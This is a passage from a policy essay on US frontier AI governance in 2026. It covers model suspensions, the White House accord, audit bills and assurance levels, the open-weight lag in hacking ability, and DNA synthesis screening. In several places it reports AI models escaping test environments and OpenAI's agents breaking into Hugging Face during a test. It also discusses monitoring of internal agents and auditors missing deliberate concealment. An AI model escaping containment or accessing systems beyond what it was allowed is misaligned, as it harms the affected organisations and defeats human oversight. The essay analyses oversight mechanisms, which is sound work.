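Ball also put too much blame on the order. The power to suspend Fable came from export control law, so the Commerce Department could have sent the same letter without the order. The order matters more to the GPT-5.6 case, because OpenAI linked its staggered release to the framework that agencies were still writing. But OpenAI had also recently seen what could happen to a company that resisted. Politico had reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

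Ball had already accepted a job at OpenAI when he wrote this, so he had a personal reason to dislike limits on its new model. Anthropic made a similar complaint in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), though it accepted more government power. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in statute. Ball would prefer regular outside audits of the companies.

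### Three marks of extraordinary intervention

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor offer a way to judge how far such measures depart from ordinary policy. They respond to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary regulation. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people as a precaution against harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal governance, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger they think its justification must be.

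They wrote when the order was only a rumour, and ranked voluntary testing "relatively low" on the scale. They thought that testing, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare for new capabilities. The low ranking seems fair for the text Trump signed, but the restrictions that followed rank much higher.

| | Order as written | Fable 5 suspension | GPT-5.6 restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
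| Is it precautionary? | Yes, although it only provides for tests | Yes; Anthropic knew of no harmful result from a jailbreak | Yes; the public had not yet used the model |
| Does it restrict people not directly responsible? | No; developers can decline to take part | Yes; Anthropic and all its customers | Yes; OpenAI and every customer without approval |
| Does it bypass normal governance? | Partly; the president acted without Congress | Partly; officials used an existing legal power but published no criteria | Yes; officials made a private request |

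The first two marks are less useful when the possible harm is very large. Few people would want to wait for a successful attack on the power grid before restricting a model that could help carry one out. Developers also influence the risk, because they choose how strong a model's safeguards are. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes justified but still prefer to invest in resilience.

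The third mark applies no matter how great the danger is, because someone who thought Fable extremely dangerous could still want officials to publish their reasons and let Anthropic appeal.

### The White House accord

Trump took a lighter approach on 29 September, when he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI. Three of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems, as Infosecurity Magazine noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

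The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the commitments. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
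- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports.

The September accord covers more than the June order, which was mainly about models' hacking ability shortly before release. The accord also covers biological and chemical threats, and it starts during training. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so the order's pre-release tests might have come too late to prevent the break-in. The accord's first commitment applies directly to such a case.

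But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard points out in *US AI accord*. Each company can presumably choose and pay its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government. According to the text, though, it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

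After the accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due by about the start of February 2027.

Officials met the companies on 3 December and set the first deadlines, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would put the controls in place. The companies also committed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance by then.

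These dates make the accord easier to check, because a company either has an auditor by January or does not. But meeting them is little evidence of good auditing, since a company could meet every date with an auditor that sees only what managers choose to show it. The dates are also not legally binding, so a company could miss them all without breaking the law.

### What a voluntary measure needs

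A voluntary measure needs a public standard, a deadline, and a consequence for ignoring it. Without a public standard, a company cannot know how to comply and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competitors equally. Either side can delay indefinitely if there is no deadline, and the companies that most need the measure can ignore it if there is no consequence. The accord now has deadlines, but companies write their own standards and face no penalty for ignoring them. The restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 had serious consequences for the companies, but no public standard or fixed end date.

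The NSA has good reason to keep some of the standard secret. If it published its tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses to look for. But it could keep the test questions classified and still publish the level of ability that makes a model dangerous, the safeguards it expects and how it reaches a decision.

The government could announce that it would object to a release only if jailbreaking the model gave attackers substantially more hacking ability than a fixed set of existing models does. Officials would have 30 days to test the model and object in writing. If they missed the deadline, the company could release it. If the company released the model despite an objection, the government would publish the objection and stop buying that company's models. The company could still decline to take part, but it would know the consequences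 in advance.

Under this rule, the Amazon report would probably not have justified an objection to Fable if Anthropic's comparison with the eight other models was correct and those models were in the fixed set. Officials would have needed to show that Fable gave attackers something those models did not. If they had such evidence, they could have summarized it in the objection, and Anthropic would have known what to fix.

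The rule would not help if a serious jailbreak appeared after release, when waiting 30 days could be dangerous. The government would need a separate emergency power for that, and Congress could require officials to give their reasons within days and let a court review them. Export controls already let officials act quickly, but in Fable's case Anthropic had to work out the government's reasons from a report by another company's researchers.

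## Federal bills that pair mandatory audits with limits on state law

When officials restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026, Congress had not passed a law setting requirements for frontier developers. Two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, had proposed one earlier that month. Their draft would make the largest developers hire outside auditors and would stop states from regulating how companies build models. Ball had suggested a similar trade in 2025, with disclosure instead of audits.

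### Ball's draft statute

Ball's model bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would require some developers to publish two kinds of document. Developers would have to publish a specification of how their models should behave, including which rules users cannot override, if they make language models for children, or if they have at least 25 million monthly American users and products that minors might foreseeably use. Companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous 36 months would have to publish a safety framework.

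These frameworks would be more demanding than SB 53's because each company would have to state what would make it stop training or withhold a model. But the draft does not require companies to report accidents to the government. It defines a critical safety incident and lets each company state in its framework what it will report, subject to any other law. The Federal Trade Commission would treat violations as unfair or deceptive business practices.

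In return, states could not impose new duties on developers for three years in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. The ban would cover only rules on how developers train, test and release models, so states could still regulate how people use them. Disclosure includes safety assessments, so the ban would probably cover new state laws like SB 53. Audits are not on the list, so states might still be able to require them.

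The draft neither requires audits nor offers a safe harbor. According to its opening findings, tort law is better suited to AI than fixed regulations or licences. But in the same year Ball proposed a certification scheme that would have blocked many tort claims, because he distrusted the courts. The two positions are consistent only if he preferred certification to lawsuits and lawsuits to licensing.

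### Ball's plan of June 2026

By June 2026, Ball thought disclosure was too weak on its own. In Hyperdimensional, he proposed that licensed private auditors check whether companies follow their own frameworks. The auditors would also examine how each company governs recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI.

The auditors would look at the whole company, not just a single model. Ball expects some future models to keep learning after release, so their weights might change every hour and differ for every user. A certificate for one version of such a model would be out of date almost immediately.

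Ball also prefers private auditors because they could pay far more than the government and buy computing power quickly. Foreign governments might accept a private auditor's findings more readily than an American agency's, which could spare companies some duplicate regulation in Europe. The government would license the auditors, and separate bodies could specialize in hacking, biology and AI self-improvement.

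Ball's 2025 certification proposal made joining voluntary and offered protection from lawsuits as the main reward. Under his new plan, the government could require the largest developers to obtain certificates, or it could encourage them by offering a safe harbor or buying models only from certified companies. Ball adds that uncertified companies would probably struggle to find insurance or large business customers anyway. He does not say which approach he prefers, but he called the House draft, which makes audits compulsory, "a giant leap" from where Congress had been earlier in the year.

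Ball writes that after the Biden administration used its power against crypto companies, even most of the industry's committed libertarians decided they preferred clear regulation. He thinks AI companies are reaching the same conclusion, and says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signalled support for the broad idea of private verification. Their support is weak evidence that the audits would be demanding, since a company can want predictable rules without wanting strict ones.

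Ball, who served in the Trump administration, has also worked across party lines. He wrote a New York Times article with Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 4 June. The draft borrows much of SB 53, including its computing threshold and $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, who would have to publish a framework and follow it.

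Within a year of the act becoming law, each would also have to hire an IVO to audit it every six months. CAISI would license the IVOs and set their conflict-of-interest rules. The draft would establish CAISI in statute, with up to $100 million a year for three years.

Auditors would be entitled to unredacted documents and to the staff, systems and records they reasonably needed. A company could impose security rules to protect its secrets, but the auditor's report to CAISI would have to describe any significant limits on access. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the auditor would have seven days to tell CAISI.

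An IVO would have to assess whether the company had followed its framework and whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough. Ball's plan concentrates on the first question. For the second, the draft uses a cost-benefit test that requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes a cost-benefit test. At 1%, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. The break-even point is 0.5%, but forecasters disagree too widely to settle whether the true chance is above or below it. Two honest auditors could therefore agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about whether its model passes.

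The draft is much stricter than SB 53 about reporting incidents. A developer would have 15 days to report any theft of model weights or loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. If lives were at immediate risk, it would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. It would also have to report any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Read literally, this could include every successful jailbreak, and CAISI might receive so many trivial reports that it missed the serious ones.

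Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A developer that reported an incident 30 days late could owe $30 million, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million regardless of the delay.

One provision could undermine enforcement because it bars any government from regulating companies using information they share with CAISI. Another provision directs CAISI to refer problems found in audits to the attorney general, but a company under investigation would surely cite the first provision in its defense.

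The disclosure and audit rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Since companies would have a year to hire an auditor, Congress might have only about four reports on each company when it decided whether to renew the rules.

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills and put the rules for frontier developers into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked.

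| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire a licensed IVO | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| How often the IVO reports | Every six months | At least every six months |
| Audits for other developers | None | Yearly, for those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
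| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | The same |

The bill separates the draft's two questions. Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its framework, and the auditor would not need a licence. Only the very largest developers would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, including for models they use only internally.

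The $1 billion spending threshold, measured over 36 months, matches the one in Ball's draft statute. But the FRONTIER Act's requirements also depend on revenue, so a laboratory that sold nothing and had no affiliates with sales would not need a framework or an audit, however much it spent. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if training became much cheaper, only Congress could extend the audit rules to companies that spend less.

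In other respects, the bill fixes weaknesses in SB 53. The under secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, so companies would no longer decide alone how much to promise. Companies would also have to send the government unredacted copies of documents they redact for publication. The reporting rules would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach as a "loss of control", although the bill's definitions do not explain that term. The bill also drops the draft's vague category of failed safeguards.

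The FRONTIER Act shields IVOs from lawsuits, whereas Ball's 2025 proposal shielded certified developers. If a model an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This could attract more auditors, since few firms would accept the risk of a lawsuit over a pandemic, but it also removes a reason for them to be careful. The main incentive in its place is the threat of losing their licence. The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a good solution.

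A company that received a bad assessment would have to respond in writing and publish a redacted copy, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting the IVO's advice. If an IVO found a developer's monitoring of its internal agents inadequate, for example, the developer could reply that it disagrees and continue as before, as long as its framework met the minimum requirements and it followed that framework.

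The government could force a change only if the risk became urgent. The commerce secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, and an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours. Any order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and a final order would also have to explain the facts behind it. When officials suspended Fable, they gave Anthropic neither an explanation of the facts nor conditions for lifting the suspension.

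This power is much stronger than any in SB 53, and its limits are unclear. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" chance of disaster. A secretary could therefore argue that a risk is present today even if the disaster is years away.

Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but asked for milder powers that would let the government make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. That would be a good change, because officials would otherwise have to choose between accepting a company's written reply and shutting down its model.

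In mid-September, the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the separate bills could be recombined for a floor vote in December. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, is the first state law to require yearly audits of frontier developers. The federal FRONTIER Act would extend yearly audits to large developers in every state and add assessments every six months for the largest.

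### What an audit could establish

An auditor who spends three weeks testing a model learns much less than one who spends a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the audit can still miss | When it might be feasible |
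|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests one system for a few weeks or months and relies heavily on what the company says | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | Already |
| AAL-2 | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, sampling its records and interviewing staff | Problems in areas it did not sample; deliberate concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Monitors the company for years, with full access to its models and the right to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
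| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments in research. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that software will monitor every AI agent during internal tests, but engineers often switch the software off to save time. An AAL-1 auditor would probably read the promise, test the public model and find nothing wrong. An AAL-2 auditor might ask for logs from ten test runs and discover that the monitor was off in four. If the company left a second test system out of its records, the AAL-2 auditor would probably miss it, but an AAL-3 auditor would have a good chance of finding it because the company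 would have to account for its computing power.

An audit of a single model can mislead even when every test is accurate. A company might protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor had tested. This supports Ball's preference for auditing the whole company.

The House bills would give auditors access closer to AAL-3 than AAL-1, since an IVO could ask for any information it reasonably needed and would stay involved between reports. But AAL-3 requires that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor. The bills let developers hire their own auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest seen with polluting plants in Gujarat. The first federal audits would therefore probably be closer to AAL-2, and could catch careless companies fairly reliably but not companies determined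 to deceive them.

No assurance level determines how much risk is acceptable. Even an AAL-4 auditor who was certain of every fact would need some estimate of the chance of catastrophe to apply the bills' cost-benefit test. The yearly check of whether a company follows its framework requires less of the auditor and could be more reliable.

Audit fees are unlikely to be a serious burden. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. For a company with $500 million in revenue, two $1 million audits would cost 0.4% of revenue. The demands on senior engineers' time and the risk of leaks could easily matter more than the fees.

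### How many auditors there are

Few organisations could do this work today, and how many depends on what counts as qualified. Ball names six organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, as the start of an industry. One of the six, the Frontier Model Forum, is an association of AI companies and would be unlikely to pass a test of independence. Experience is also limited. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, only some very recent assessments had reached even AAL-1.

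The sponsors seem to have noticed that there might be too few IVOs. The June draft would have required large developers to hire a licensed IVO within a year, whether or not enough existed. The FRONTIER Act would start that requirement a year after the government first licensed an IVO able to take on a client. IVOs could subcontract work to specialists, so a small group that tests only for biological risks could take part. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, would report every year on how many IVOs there were and how independent they seemed.

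This avoids punishing companies for a shortage of auditors, but the assessments might never start. To license an IVO, the under secretary must find that every part of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses are acceptably safe. Critics of Ball's 2025 proposal doubted that any existing safety assessment could justify such a claim, and an under secretary who agreed would license no IVOs. Applying the test loosely could allow assessments to begin, but an IVO's approval would then be weaker evidence of safety than the bill's wording suggests.

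### The preemption bargain

Congress had already rejected preemption that came without federal safety rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A later attempt to attach preemption to a defence bill also failed. Obernolte and Trahan cut the period to three years and added the audits.

The draft Great American AI Act would stop states from regulating how developers build models but let them regulate how people use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) summarizes an article in which the sponsors argued for more uniform rules and said AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it. In their summary of the FRONTIER Act, they also promise to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

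The line between building and using a model is hard to draw. Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. That law is clearly about development, but the draft would also displace parts of a law on watermarks, which help people recognize AI-generated content after someone has used a model. Colorado's new law mainly regulates uses of AI, but it also requires developers to tell their business customers what kinds of data they trained on. A developer could argue that the draft would displace that duty too.

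Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labor unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours. Broadband Breakfast describes two general objections to preemption. Worker and consumer advocates say it takes away tools that states already use, and some policy analysts fear that federal rules will set a maximum level of protection rather than a minimum.

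These objections are strong for some laws and weak for others. On catastrophic risk, the federal rules would be stricter in several ways than the state rules they replace. They would require audits, which California does not, define incidents more broadly and set much larger fines. State attorneys general could ask to receive the incident reports and could sue companies themselves. On training data, states would lose a law and get no equivalent, because the draft's list of required disclosures does not mention training data. People who worry mainly about catastrophe could reasonably accept this bargain, but an artist who wants to know whether a model copied her work would have good reason to reject it.

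Safety advocates have been more favourable, particularly to the July bill. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called it a "positive step" in the L.A. Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). The newspaper's columnist considered the bill's rules the strongest yet proposed at federal level. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation gave more qualified support in its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

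Optimists who dislike audits face a harder choice. Thierer wants Congress to displace state rules on frontier models, but he opposes mandatory audits. Stout distrusts private verifiers and the state power behind them, and he would have further reason to object to the FRONTIER Act because of its emergency orders. Both could hope for preemption with fewer conditions, but the 99 to 1 vote suggests that Congress will not pass it. If no federal law passes, companies will still face Illinois's audits and three state frontier laws. Someone who thinks the risks are small might find the draft's trade of audits for preemption less burdensome.

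The June draft gave developers a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. If Congress displaced the state laws at the start of that year, companies could spend it with no binding duty to follow a framework. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state law in force until the matching federal duty begins.

The expiry date gives states some protection. If Congress did nothing for three years, the federal audits would end, but states would regain their power to regulate AI development. Companies that valued a single national rulebook would therefore have a reason to lobby for renewing the audits along with preemption. The bargain would be much worse for states if a later Congress made preemption permanent and let the audits lapse.

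## Defences against particular threats: gene synthesis and software flaws

The bills in Congress concentrate on what AI developers do. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into protecting the things attackers need, such as DNA suppliers, and the things they want to damage, such as hospital computers. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call this approach resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI, for example with licences to build models, bans on open-weight releases and export controls on chips.

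### The argument against restricting models

Their first reason is that knowledge of how to build AI has already spread. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and a rich company or state can easily afford to train an advanced model. Better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering the price, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. To stop the spread, governments would need unprecedented international cooperation and increasingly harsh enforcement as training became cheaper.

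Nuclear weapons are easier to control than AI because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Advanced chips come closest, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that chip export controls can keep dangerous abilities from becoming widely available.

Optimist policy writers also think that keeping AI models scarce creates dangers. If thousands of products depend on a few models, a flaw in one model exposes all the products built on it. Computer worms did so much damage in the 2000s partly because so many people used Microsoft Windows. A country that relied on scarcity would also have few other defences if someone leaked or stole a model's weights.

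Defences outside the model work whichever model the attacker uses. Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot to write a persuasive email to a company's employees. Nothing in the request shows whether he is selling software or stealing passwords, so the model must either refuse many honest customers or help some thieves. An email filter has better evidence because it can check the sender and the links. It can also stop a message that the criminal wrote himself.

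Phishing suits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better than a biological example would, since a request for help in making a virus more infectious is suspicious in almost any context. They accept that safeguards inside models hinder casual attackers. But these safeguards give no protection once an attacker can download a comparable model and remove its safeguards.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort their measures into four groups:

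- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the capacity to respond, through research funding, technical experts in government, transparency rules and international cooperation.
- Measures that help however AI develops, including early warning systems, defences against known threats, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.
- Measures that help if AI is a normal technology, including open-weight releases, wide access to AI for defence, and several competing regulators in place of one.

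*AI as Normal Technology* sorts measures for resilience into four groups. Gene synthesis screening belongs to the third group, which contains measures that help however AI develops. AI-assisted repair of software belongs partly to the fourth, because defenders need access to models that are good at hacking. The paper warns that measures in the fourth group "might make it harder to control a potential superintelligent AI", but still recommends them, cautiously and with a readiness to change course.

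### How many months a restriction buys

If a government keeps a powerful model from the public, attackers can wait for an open-weight model that does the same things. Narayanan and Kapoor say the wait would be "at most a few months".

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks and a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026. It matched a closed model from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the simulated attack.

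The research group Epoch AI has made similar estimates with its own indexes, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the latest.

| What the researchers measured | Date | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking (AISI) | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
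| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |

The true gap between open and closed models may be larger. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI's simulated networks also lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

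AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. When AISI tested that model in April 2026, it saw one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever observed. If open-weight models stayed six or seven months behind, they would match Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. If the gap were twice as long, they would match it between April and June 2027.

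Congress could not give defenders much more time by banning American open-weight models, because the leading ones are Chinese. The estimates therefore support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting a closed model gains only limited time. But half a year can help a great deal if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses the model can find.

### Screening orders for DNA

A dangerous virus designed on a computer can't harm anyone until someone makes it. Some laboratories make custom DNA on the premises with benchtop synthesizers, and many order it online from synthesis companies. Gene synthesis screening is a security check on these orders.

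ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how gene synthesis suppliers screen orders. They compare the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check whether the customer seems suspicious, and then fill, delay or refuse the order. A match does not prove bad intent, since vaccine researchers also need parts of dangerous viruses. In ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, the US health department advises suppliers to verify that anyone who receives a "sequence of concern" has a legitimate use for it and to keep a record of the transfer.

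Gene synthesis screening in the United States was voluntary for most of its history. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government first published guidance in 2010, and industry turned it into standards. In 2024, a Biden administration framework made screening a condition of federal research funding. President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace that framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

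The replacement, a policy called NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, explains it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

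The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening systems. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers had largely attested to their own compliance. The new policy also requires benchtop synthesizers to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

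The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It has large gaps because its legal force comes from federal funding:

| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Scientists and institutions with federal life sciences funding | Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals |
| Suppliers | Those that sell to federally funded buyers | Those that sell only to private customers |
| Benchtop synthesizers | New machines for federally funded buyers | Machines already in use |

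A supplier with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but the policy does not require it. A supplier with only private customers can save money by screening nobody. NTI wants Congress to close this gap by combining two bipartisan bills, one in each chamber, into a law that covers every supplier. Under its plan, the Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that scientists interviewed by *Science* pointed out other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought a determined attacker might still get around the length threshold. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted there are many ways to alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA from scratch. Both considered screening worthwhile, and Gronvall also wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

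Foreign suppliers are a further problem. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China. A strict American law could still influence some of them, because foreign companies would have to screen orders to sell to American customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that this commercial pressure may spread screening without a treaty.

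### What screening costs and how well it works

Screening seems fairly cheap. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) cite an analysis of the United Kingdom that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent, and they expect a broadly similar result in the United States. The estimate presumably depends on an assumed chance of attack, a kind of number Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. If the benefit is proportional to that chance, screening would still pay for itself as long as the true chance were at least about 29% of the assumed one.

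Gene synthesis companies that already screen orders have a commercial reason to want a law, because they pay for checks that some competitors skip. The major American suppliers have endorsed rules for the whole market. AI companies also have reason to like screening, because they bear almost none of the cost. In June 2026, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, backed an open letter calling for mandatory checks. The signatories also included life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

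It is less certain how well current screening works. The basic method compares sequences with known threats, so an unfamiliar sequence that does the same harm might get through. A 2025 study in *Science*, led by Microsoft researchers, tested screening software on harmful proteins redesigned by AI. Some programs missed many of them. Updates improved detection considerably, but the programs still missed a few. The researchers worked entirely on computers, so they could not show how many of the redesigned proteins would have functioned.

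A better system would screen sequences by what they do. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported that a federal standard due to take effect in October 2026 would require suppliers to screen this way, but that the guidance on how to do so had not appeared. NIST must now provide much of that guidance, and NSTM-6 makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding".

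The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those would catch a particular order, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of getting caught.

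If a refusal had no consequences, an attacker could try other suppliers. With three independent attempts, each with a 28% chance of success, he would have about a 63% chance that at least one supplier filled the order. If the first refusal led the police to him, his chance would stay at 28%. Reporting suspicious orders is therefore almost as important as detecting them. NSTM-6 improves on the old framework by having screening systems report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI.

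Knowing which suppliers do not screen orders would help an attacker even more. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and public disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. In this unusual case, publishing more about companies' safety practices could make people less safe.

Screening shares some features that Narayanan and Kapoor dislike in nonproliferation. As a precaution, it restricts companies that have harmed nobody, and one careless supplier can undermine it. The two differ mostly in degree. A DNA supplier can check an order without stopping honest scientists from getting what they need, while a ban on a model takes it away from everyone. DNA is also easier to control than a file that anyone can copy, because it is a physical product that a company has to ship.

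### Finding flaws in software

Software has no equivalent of the DNA supplier. An attacker who has found a flaw in a hospital's system needs only an internet connection, so the hospital's main protection is to fix the flaw first.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the history of automated bug-finding is encouraging. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and records which ones make it crash. Symbolic execution tools work through the paths a program can take and calculate which inputs lead to each. For years, these tools have been better than people at finding many kinds of flaw, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more from the tools than attackers did because defenders knew their own systems better and had money to spend on testing.

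The two writers admit that earlier changes were painful. When computer worms first spread across the internet, attackers had a clear advantage for a while, and teenagers took down major shopping sites and search engines. Companies recovered by paying outsiders to report flaws, building safer browsers and operating systems, and distributing fixes faster.

AI may help attackers more than fuzzers did. A fuzzer can reveal that a program crashes, but turning the crash into a working attack used to take scarce expertise. According to Anthropic, its best models have largely removed that bottleneck.

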